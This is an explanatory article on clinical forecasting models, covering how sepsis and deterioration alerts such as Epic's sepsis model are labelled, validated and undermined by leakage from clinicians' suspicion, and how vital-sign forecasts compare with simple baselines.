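# Forecasting patients' health over time: the reliability and safety of models for disease onset, treatment response and vital signs

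## What clinical forecasters predict and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical forecaster is a model that uses a patient's record up to now to predict a later measurement, event or response to treatment. Some predict events only minutes ahead, such as a fall in blood pressure during surgery, while others predict the onset of a chronic disease years ahead. The simplest forecasters need no computer. Nurses add up points for an abnormal pulse or temperature and call a doctor when the total is high. Electronic records made larger models practical, because software can now collect measurements, laboratory results and drugs and update the patient's risk every few minutes. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Patients are more likely to survive sepsis if they are treated early.

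### One patient and three uses

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is on a surgical ward three days after a hip operation. A blood sample from 06:00 shows normal creatinine, a marker of kidney function. At 08:00 a nurse records a pulse of 96, a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two figures) of 124 and a temperature of 37.8 °C. At 08:15 she takes her usual blood pressure tablet. Nobody measures anything again until 13:00, when her pulse is 104, her systolic pressure is 108, her temperature is 38.4 °C and she is breathing 22 times a minute. A model that runs then has a current pulse reading, a creatinine result seven hours old and a five-hour gap in her vital signs.

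Intensive care records are also uneven. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 stays, in which the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours and creatinine in only 4%. A common way to fill the gaps is to repeat the last value until a new one arrives. *Time Series Analysis for Clinical Data* explains that this assumes the patient was stable in between, which is least safe when the gaps are long. The timing of measurements is also informative, since staff measure more often when they are worried. A model can learn to treat frequent readings as a sign of illness, and may then underestimate how sick a patient is on a ward with too few nurses to take them.

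At 13:00 the ward team might want to know whether this woman will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. A model of disease onset estimates the probability, and the 12 hours it covers are called the prediction horizon. The team might instead want a forecast of her vital signs. The model then predicts a series of values, such as her blood pressure for each of the next six hours, ideally with a range around each value.

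The doctor may also want to know how she would respond to treatment, such as whether giving 250 ml of fluid into a vein would raise her blood pressure compared with waiting. This is much harder to learn from records, because each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient had. Doctors also treat the sickest patients most, so a helpful drug can look harmful in the data. Li and colleagues added simulated doses with known effects to real records, then tested 16 standard methods on a dosing pattern that no patient had received. None of the methods did better than assuming the doses had no effect.

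### Two routes to a warning

A model can, for example, predict low blood pressure (hypotension) directly, or it can forecast blood pressure and then check the forecast against a limit. Clinicians often summarise blood pressure as mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over a heartbeat, and commonly call a MAP below 65 mmHg hypotension. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) describes a widely adopted example of direct prediction, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which uses features of the arterial pressure wave during surgery to predict hypotension 5 to 15 minutes ahead. *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (2025) instead uses a model to forecast the blood pressure series, then applies a rule to find any stretch below the limit that lasts long enough to count as hypotension.

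Forecasting first lets a clinician look at the predicted curve and judge whether it is plausible, but averaging possible outcomes can hide a risk. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of staying at a MAP of 75 and a 20% chance of dropping to 50. The average is 70, which is above the limit, so a rule that checks the average forecast raises no alarm. A direct model would give a 20% risk.

One remedy is to generate many possible futures and count how many cross the limit. Nie, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* for six vital signs in 6,882 intensive care patients, using 24 hours of history to forecast the next six. Their central forecasts still smoothed out abrupt falls in blood pressure. They also tested two ways of predicting a deterioration label that came with the dataset. Risk derived from the forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.603, against 0.650 for a network trained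 directly on the label. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The label probably reflected information that the six vital signs don't capture, so the gap might be smaller for hypotension, which is defined by a limit on blood pressure, one of the quantities forecast.

A good forecast does not guarantee a useful alert. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026) scores its blood pressure forecasts and its alerts separately. One alert rule caught 96 of the 589 occasions on which it could have given a new warning, and only 14% of its alerts were correct.

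### The models in use

The oldest family is the points score. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), gives points for how far each of six routine measurements is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen (Royal College of Physicians, *The National Early Warning Score*). The woman on the surgical ward had 1 point at 08:00, for her pulse. At 13:00 she has 2 for her breathing rate and 1 each for pulse, blood pressure, temperature and an oxygen saturation of 95%, which makes 6 (Royal College of Physicians, *The NEWS scoring system*, 2017). Her low score at 08:00 also explains the gap in her record. *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) sets observations at least every four to six hours for a total of 1 to 4, at least hourly for 5 or more, and continuous monitoring for 7 or more.

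Regression replaces the hand-set points with weights that a computer fits to data from past patients, then converts the weighted sum into a probability. The first Epic Sepsis Model, which the American health records company Epic Systems released in 2018, is a regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. They can capture combinations, such as a fast pulse mattering more when blood pressure is also low. Epic's second version, from 2022, uses boosted trees. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and drugs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

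Recurrent networks read the record in time order and update a running summary at each step. Some versions move a measurement towards the population average as it ages. Transformers compare entries across the whole record and learn which earlier ones matter for the prediction. ICare-DT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on 140,473 intensive care stays, recomputes its summary of the patient every hour.

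Pretrained time series models learn general patterns from large collections of data before being applied to a particular task. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a finance paper, describes general-purpose models, which train on series from fields such as weather, energy and retail and can forecast a new series without further training. Medical versions train on data closer to their intended use, such as physiological signals. The model in *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026) uses one to five minutes of arterial pressure to predict new hypotension in the following five minutes.

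Newer types of model do not reliably predict better than older ones. Models fitted to data can beat a points score. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* (Lashen, St John and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours at one Abu Dhabi hospital, and found an AUROC of 0.778 for boosted trees and 0.682 for the original NEWS. But the boosted trees also beat a neural network, which scored 0.756. Li and colleagues report that boosted trees were slightly stronger than their transformer at forecasting when vital signs would cross a set level, given the same hours of data. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, logistic regression caught more of the true cases than any of the neural networks when each model could flag only 5% of the time windows.

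### Measuring accuracy with 1,000 patients

Suppose a model scores 1,000 hospital patients, 20 of whom later develop sepsis, and staff receive an alert for every patient whose score passes a threshold. These numbers are invented but close to what a real hospital might get.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| No alert | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

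Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are followed by the event, here 12 of 61, or about 20%. The number needed to evaluate is one divided by the PPV. It is the average number of alerts a clinician must check to find one real case, here about five.

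The share of correct predictions is nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare events. This model is correct for about 943 of every 1,000 patients, but a model that never raised an alert would be correct for about 980.

The low PPV follows from arithmetic. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event, 2% in the table, and

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

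False alerts outnumber true ones by about four to one because 5% of the 980 patients without sepsis is 49 people, while 60% of the 20 with sepsis is 12. If sepsis were ten times as common and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would produce 120 true alerts and 40 false ones, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 75%. For PPV to reach 50% in the original ward without losing any of the 12 true alerts, specificity would have to rise from 95% to nearly 99%.

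AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on prevalence. With 20 septic patients and 980 others, there are 19,600 possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the septic patient has the higher score. Even at a high AUROC of 0.92, an average of about 78 non-septic patients score higher than each septic patient. Any alert threshold low enough to flag a septic patient ranked below 78 others also flags those 78.

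Real results follow the same pattern, with mostly false alerts for rare events despite a high AUROC or specificity. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second Epic model at four health systems. At one of them, the model had an AUROC of 0.92 but a PPV of 20%, with sepsis in 1.8% of stays. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports a specificity of 97.7% for an event with 2.8% prevalence, but about three false alerts for each true one. At the threshold used, the model caught only 26.6% of the events.

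Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 100 patients whom a model puts at 10% risk, about 10 should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every predicted risk by ten, for example, would leave the AUROC unchanged but make accurate probabilities ten times too low. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.798 for ICare-DT's forecast of death within 48 hours, but the average predicted risk was 0.23% when 2.6% of patients died. Part of that gap arises because the forecast counts a death only if it comes before certain other events. Even so, a doctor who read the forecast as a patient's overall risk of dying within 48 hours would, on average, underestimate that risk.

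Lead time is the gap between a correct alert and the event it predicted. If the model raises an alert for the woman on the surgical ward at 13:00 and she meets the criteria for sepsis at 18:00, the lead time is five hours. That alert is correct if the model has a 12-hour horizon but a false positive if the horizon is four hours, so a PPV means little unless its horizon is also reported.

Evaluations also differ in whether they count patients or predictions. The table uses encounter-level evaluation, which counts each patient once, usually based on the highest or first high score of the stay. Prediction-level evaluation checks every prediction against what happened within its horizon. A model that rescores patients every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions a day for each patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many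 studies count only by patient.

### How widely hospitals use them

By August 2025, the second version of Epic's sepsis model was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, according to Epic's own count, which Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 organisations still used the first version. The model's wide use owes much to Epic's position as a supplier of records software. Epic held 43.7% of the American acute care hospital market in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals going live on Epic in 2026, by state*.

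The broadest recent figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed a survey of 2,203 American hospitals conducted between April and October 2025. Seventy per cent used AI to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks, and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients. Fewer used it to recommend treatments (41%) or monitor health (39%), and these categories could include tools that don't forecast anything. The paper puts overall use of predictive AI at 66% in its text and 69% in a table. Both are below the 70% reported for one use alone, so the figures are best treated as approximate. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the supplier of their records system.

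Hospitals also run live models that are not specific to sepsis. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that eleven RWJBarnabas Health hospitals use a modified version of another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which recalculates a score from 31 variables every 15 minutes. In 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* reported that thirteen Cleveland Clinic hospitals had a sepsis system from Bayesian Health, an Epic competitor, with plans to expand it. In England the standard tool is still a points score, NEWS2, which NHS England has endorsed for identifying acutely ill patients.

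### The harm of a wrong forecast

The eight septic patients in the table who had no alert suffer the first kind of harm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Part of that association may reflect differences between the patients who waited and those who did not, but it is why hospitals want the warning early. In many evaluations, an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics counts as a success even though it does nothing for the patient. The lack of an alert can also cause harm if it reassures staff and they look less closely than they would have without a model.

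The 49 false alerts can also do harm. If the woman on the surgical ward needs oxygen at 14:00 and nothing else changes, her NEWS2 total rises from 6 to 8. With a suspected infection, that puts her in the high-risk band of *Suspected sepsis* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* recommends giving broad-spectrum antibiotics into a vein within an hour if she has not already had them for this episode. If the real cause is a clot in the lung, she gets a drug she does not need and the right diagnosis is delayed. For low-risk patients, NICE allows doctors to consider delaying antibiotics for up to six hours while they look for a more specific diagnosis. Clinical Services Journal's *Updated NICE guidance on sepsis* reports that this is partly to avoid overusing antibiotics. Even a false alert that leads to no treatment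 takes a nurse or doctor away from other patients, and staff who get four false alerts for every true one may start responding to all of them more slowly.

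## Defining the event and the moment of prediction

Filling in the table of 1,000 patients requires knowing which 20 had sepsis. Hospital records rarely show this definitively, so a team building a model has to infer it from the measurements, orders and treatments that staff recorded. The inferred outcome is called a label. The model learns to predict it, and evaluators later check the model's forecasts against it. Many teams derive their labels from Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that specialists published in 2016.

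### From Sepsis-3 to a label

The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Wong and colleagues turned this into a rule that software can apply to a patient's record. An infection counts as suspected if staff ordered a culture (a test that tries to grow bacteria from blood or another body fluid) and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. The rise must occur between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

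Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics at 14:00 for the woman on the surgical ward. At 18:00 a result shows that her creatinine has risen enough for two SOFA points, and at 22:00 she has her second dose of antibiotics. The rule labels her a sepsis case with onset at 18:00, but nobody could have applied it until the second dose at 22:00.

If nobody had suspected an infection, she would have had no culture and no antibiotics, and the rule would have labelled her a non-case even if she had died of sepsis. The rule therefore misses every untreated case. A model trained on these labels learns that patients like her do not have sepsis, and any alert for her counts as false in an evaluation. SOFA has a similar gap, because her kidney points depend on a blood test, and software often treats a missing result as normal. The rule can also count too many cases. If a clot in the lung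 lowers a patient's oxygen, and a doctor takes cultures and gives two days of antibiotics as a precaution, the rule may label the patient as having sepsis.

Alerts can also affect the labels. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied a model whose alerts were visible to staff, and acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted cultures and antibiotics. A patient with organ dysfunction from another cause could then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria because of the alert, and the alert would be counted as correct.

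Teams also apply the definition differently. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025) allows antibiotics up to 72 hours after the culture, while Wong and colleagues allow 24. A patient with a culture on Monday morning and a first antibiotic on Wednesday morning has a suspected infection only under the first rule. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) had no culture data and had to adjust the definition, which may make the labels less specific, according to the paper.

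Researchers also have to choose the time of onset. Ostermayer and colleagues put it at the moment the SOFA score rises. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used two other American definitions. One requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other, and they dated onset to whichever came later. If organ dysfunction appears at 10:00 and the signs of inflammation at 14:00, an alert at noon comes after onset by the SOFA method but before onset by this one.

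### Leakage from clinicians' suspicion

Suppose the model raises an alert at 15:00 for the woman on the surgical ward. She meets the Sepsis-3 criteria at 18:00, so the alert counts as a success, three hours ahead of the label. But the doctor ordered antibiotics at 14:00, so the alert came an hour too late to inform that decision.

The gap between treatment and label may often be wider than this. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using written accounts of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Because all eight cases were sepsis, the clinicians may have been more willing to treat than they would be on a ward where most patients with a fever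 don't have it. But even half that gap would be longer than a three-hour lead time.

The order at 14:00 may also have caused the alert at 15:00. The label requires antibiotics, so many patients in the training data have an antibiotic order shortly before onset. A model that takes these orders as inputs will learn to raise its risk estimate when one appears. Its AUROC improves, but it has mostly learned to detect that a doctor is already worried. Using information that exists only because staff already suspect the disease is called leakage.

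Leaving out antibiotics does not solve the problem, because other parts of the record also reflect what staff were thinking. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well 272 types of laboratory test predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of these tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with survival. The timing of a test, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test, predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests compared.

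Both the result of a test and the time it was done can help predict survival. Doctors use white blood cell counts to look for infection, and seldom order one at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that time. Agniel and colleagues found that the difference arose partly, but not entirely, because patients tested at night were more often staying in hospital.

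They do not regard these patterns as errors to remove, because the patterns carry real information and can improve predictions. Whether a model should use them depends on who receives the forecast. A model that picks up doctors' suspicions may help a manager plan tomorrow's intensive care beds, but a doctor who has just ordered a culture learns little from an alert triggered by that order. Developers can at least measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to a model's predictions, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does with control analyses.

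### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first Epic Sepsis Model had problems with both its inputs and its label. Epic developed it on data from three health care organisations. Its inputs were age and other personal details, existing diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and drugs, including antibiotics. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes, and Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

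Epic's sepsis label came from billing codes, and onset was set at the time a clinician intervened, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will act, including their delays, and cases they miss may never enter the data. Billing codes also have their own biases. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of albumin, a fluid that costs more than the usual salt solutions. Patients who get albumin are more likely to have a sepsis billing code, while among those who get the cheaper fluids, only the most severe cases may have one. Outside accounts of Epic's label also differ. Ostermayer and colleagues describe it as based on lactate, a blood marker that rises in severe sepsis.

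The best-known test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Of these, 2,552 involved sepsis. The study defined sepsis by either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a combination of diagnosis codes, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, rather than by Epic's label. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan.

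At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so clinicians would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843. An alert might have helped the other 183, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

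Epic disputed the study, arguing that the model would probably have caught those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This is a fair point, but the benefit has to be weighed against the other 6,788 hospitalisations with alerts. Epic also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*). But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic suggested, and a higher one could only have lowered the sensitivity below 33%. In another validation, higher thresholds reduced false positives but missed too many cases and made late detection worse (EHRIntelligence).

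Other hospitals have had results similar to Michigan's, although the model's performance varied. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a later study that found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Ostermayer and colleagues tested the model in two county emergency departments in Houston, using Sepsis-3 labels and all 145,885 adult visits in 2023. The model raised alerts in 7,183 visits, and sepsis began within the next six hours in only 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6%.

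The paper reports a six-hour sensitivity of 14.7%, but this leaves out 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came at other times. The 550 patients with an alert in the six hours before onset are only 10% of all 5,433 sepsis cases. If an alert at any point in the stay counts, sensitivity rises to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4%, but about half of those correct alerts came after onset, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The paper also reports 1,126 alerts in the six hours before onset, about twice the 550 in its table, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. On either count, most sepsis patients had no alert in that period.

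### Counting only predictions made before treatment

Kamran and colleagues tested the first Epic model again at Michigan to see how well it predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. They used 77,582 hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. At least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of cases. The most common first order was a lactate test.

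They scored each hospitalisation by its highest prediction and used three different cut-off times, with an alert threshold of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model and the patients were essentially the same in each row. Many of the predictions in the top row came after the patient already had sepsis, so a hospital shown only that row would wrongly think it had an excellent model. In the bottom row, which is closest to what a doctor needs, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

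Leakage explains only part of the fall. Earlier predictions are also based on less information. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. Using the highest score may also have made the model look worse, because half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances to reach a high score.

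Kamran and colleagues allowed for the harder task by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any suspicion, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 roughly indicates how much more Epic's model relied on clinicians' actions. At 0.51, the comparison model did little better than chance, so removing orders from the inputs was not enough to produce a useful early warning.

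*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, includes Epic's reply that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. An AUROC cannot show whether the model improves outcomes, because they also depend on how staff respond to alerts. Epic's second version lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues compared it with clinicians' recognition of sepsis.

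### Work on cleaner labels

Sepsis labels are hard to improve because each obvious source has a flaw. Billing codes are imprecise, patients may not meet the Sepsis-3 criteria until hours after treatment, and the time of treatment reflects doctors' habits. Experts can read each chart and decide whether and when sepsis began, but this is slow. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is on automating that reading.

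*Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (Homayouni, Morrell and colleagues, 2026) describes software that identifies when severe sepsis began, using structured data and clinicians' notes. The researchers tested it against 2,030 manually reviewed sepsis cases from a health system in southeast Michigan. The software's onset times were on average 20 minutes earlier than the reviewers', and adding the notes improved detection. An average can hide larger errors in both directions. Because the test used only known sepsis cases, it does not show whether the software would find cases that staff had missed.

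Language models can also extract the timing of events from text. Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2026), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, used them to find clinical events in case reports and place each one in time. They point out that case reports and discharge summaries may be the most complete accounts of a patient's illness, but staff finish them only after the stay. A team can therefore use a summary to build a label, but not as an input to a live model. Summaries help with labelling because they may record an infection that nobody recognised on the first day.

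Yesil (2026), in *AI spots sepsis early using less data*, summarises a preprint about STRIDE, which used a language model to correct sepsis labels from discharge summaries. The study covered 356,610 encounters at seven hospitals. With eight hours of data, the prediction model had an AUROC of 0.960 in the data used to develop it, but 0.878 in a separate group of patients whose diagnoses doctors had reviewed. Differences between the two groups may explain some of the drop, but the higher figure probably also reflects how well the model had learned its own labels.

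The lower result is still well above the first Epic model's 0.63 at Michigan, though the patients and labels differ too much for a direct comparison. At a sensitivity of 80%, specificity was 78.2%. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 20 of them with sepsis, the model would produce 16 true alerts and about 214 false ones. Cleaner labels can improve a model and make its evaluation more accurate, but most alerts on this ward would still be false.

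### What a team should write down

A team should make and record five choices before it trains a model, because each can change the reported accuracy without changing how useful the model is. The entries below are an invented example for the surgical ward.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | First time the patient meets Sepsis-3, with exact time windows and a rule for missing results |
| Start of risk | Arrival on the ward after surgery |
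| Horizon | 12 hours from each hourly prediction |
| Permitted inputs | Age, past diagnoses, vital signs and routine blood results, but no orders for cultures, lactate or antibiotics |
| Exclusions | Patients already receiving treatment for an infection on arrival |

The definition of the event needs enough detail for another team to reproduce the label from the same records. On this ward, the definition should also specify how to handle antibiotics that surgeons routinely give to prevent infection. Otherwise, some patients will meet half the definition even though nobody suspects they are ill.

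The start of risk is the first moment at which the model could make a useful prediction. The paper on causal analysis of records recommends stating which event brings a patient into the study. The team also has to decide when predictions stop counting. For an early warning of sepsis, the main analysis should count predictions up to the first culture or antibiotic order, and a second analysis should count them up to Sepsis-3 onset. The difference between the two results gives some idea of how much of the accuracy comes from predictions made after doctors already suspected infection.

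The horizon can change the results greatly. At Michigan, clinicians would have had to check about eight patients per sepsis case if each hospitalisation counted once. If they had reassessed patients each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would have been 109, according to Healthcare Innovation. Some datasets have a horizon built into the label. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses data from a 2019 public competition, which marks every hour from six hours before onset as positive, including any hours after onset. Recognising sepsis that has already begun can therefore count as a correct prediction.

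For each permitted input, the team should record when it became available to the model. If a nurse takes blood at 06:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 07:10, a prediction made at 06:30 must not use that result. Past records may list the result under the time of the sample, which makes this mistake easy. A blood result also shows that somebody ordered the test, so the team should check how well a version of the model performs when it uses only which tests staff ordered and when, not the results. If that version performs nearly as well, the full model may be relying mainly on clinicians' suspicion.

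Exclusions can remove the patients who are hardest to predict. Kamran and colleagues left out patients who arrived with sepsis and those who met the criteria or received treatment before their first vital signs, reasonably, since no model could have warned anyone in time. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met Sepsis-3 within the first hour without a blood count, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The published sensitivity does not cover the excluded patients, so a hospital where many patients are already very ill on arrival needs to know how many were excluded.

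## Forecasting vital signs minutes to hours ahead

Forecasting pulse or blood pressure avoids much of the trouble with sepsis labels, because the next reading shows whether the forecast was right. But a team that turns the forecast into a warning has a similar problem, because it must decide which moments count as the event and which count as non-events. A long dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), the best-known forecaster of this kind, centres on that decision.

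### Making and scoring a forecast

Readings arrive at uneven times, so researchers usually put them on a regular time grid first. Nie and colleagues used one-hour steps and took the median of the readings in each hour. If an hour had no reading, they carried the previous value forward. They also gave the model the age of each value so that it could give less weight to old ones. The model forecasts all of the next six hours at once. Some models instead predict one step at a time and use each prediction as input for the next, so an early error can grow.

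Researchers score each forecast against the reading that staff later recorded, and skip any hour without a reading. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference, so one large error raises it more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

In an invented example, a patient's MAP was 80 mmHg an hour ago and is 76 now. Over the next three hours it turns out to be 75, 77 and 68.

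| Forecast | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last value repeated | 76 | 76 | 76 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Straight line | 72 | 68 | 64 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Trained model | 76 | 75 | 74 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The trained model has the smallest error on both measures, but on the first it beats repeating the last value by only 0.3 mmHg. The straight-line forecast has the worst score but comes closest to predicting the drop in the third hour. Most hours in a hospital are uneventful, so a model can score well on average by predicting mid-range values and still miss the drops that matter.

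### The last value and other simple rivals

Repeating the last value needs no training, and it is hard to beat over a few minutes because blood pressure seldom changes much in that time. A forecasting model is useful only if it is more accurate than this baseline. Hinrichs, Roeschl and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for patients recovering from heart and chest surgery in *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit*. They trained neural networks on data from 19,865 patients at a German heart centre, then tested nine methods on 2,483 other patients there and 7,477 in American intensive care units. Every five minutes, each method forecast six vital signs at steps from 5 to 120 minutes ahead.

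Five minutes ahead, the neural networks were only slightly better than the simple methods, but their advantage grew with the horizon. A recurrent network did best, ahead of a transformer. Exponential smoothing and the Theta method, two statistical methods that can extend a recent trend, did worst at 60 and 120 minutes, much worse than repeating the last value.

Hinrichs and colleagues suggest that the trend methods failed because they fit each patient separately. Such methods cannot learn that a falling pressure in intensive care rarely keeps falling, because staff treat it. Networks that train on thousands of patients can learn this indirectly, so their forecasts describe what tends to happen when staff treat patients as usual. If a network predicts that a MAP of 62 will recover within the hour, it may be because staff usually gave a drug at that point. A nurse who is reassured by the forecast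 and waits would then be withholding the treatment that the predicted recovery depends on.

Complex models can offer little improvement over simple ones, even at longer horizons. Nie and colleagues scaled their errors by the usual spread of each vital sign, and repeating the last value gave an average error of 0.452. A linear model, which multiplies past values by learned weights and adds them up, reduced this to 0.380. The best of the neural networks reached 0.376, and the paper's new model reached 0.377. The linear model therefore achieved about 95% of the largest improvement by any method.

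In ordinary units, the new model's forecasts missed by an average of 6.6 beats a minute for heart rate, 1.6 percentage points for oxygen saturation and 7.7 mmHg for MAP. A forecast MAP of 72 is 7 mmHg above the usual limit for hypotension, which is less than the average error, so a doctor can tell little from that forecast alone about whether the patient will become hypotensive. The scaled error rose from 0.338 one hour ahead to 0.405 six hours ahead. It was also higher in the 24 hours before a patient deteriorated than in patients who did not deteriorate, about 0.395 against 0.376. None of the 13 methods predicted the direction of change correctly more than 46% of the time.

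Some papers do not compare their models with the simplest forecast, which repeats the last measured value. *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used 12 hours of history to forecast vital signs over the next two hours in ten-minute steps, with a range around each value. It reports that its model's error for heart rate and blood pressure was nearly 70% lower than that of the standard transformer it extends. None of the six methods in its comparison is the last-value forecast. In the results from Nie and colleagues, all the trained methods were within about 6% of one another, so a gap of nearly 70% between two related networks is surprising. Without a simple baseline, it is hard to tell whether OmniTFT performed unusually well or the standard transformer performed unusually poorly.

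### Pretrained models

A pretrained model might spare a hospital from collecting thousands of its own records, but until recently developers had built few such models for intensive care time series. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) reports that much of the work on pretrained time series models dealt only with forecasting non-medical data, while medical models were trained on billing codes and written reports. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) still called intensive care series relatively underexplored and stated that general-purpose pretrained models often perform poorly in health care. It describes ICareFM as the first model pretrained without labels on several pooled intensive care datasets.

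A general forecasting model will probably be hard to move to the bedside. Electricity use and shop sales repeat by the day and the week, and a model trained on them learns those cycles. Hinrichs and colleagues left seasonal terms out of their statistical methods because vital signs at five-minute intervals have no such pattern. Treatment also changes vital signs in ways that have no counterpart in weather data.

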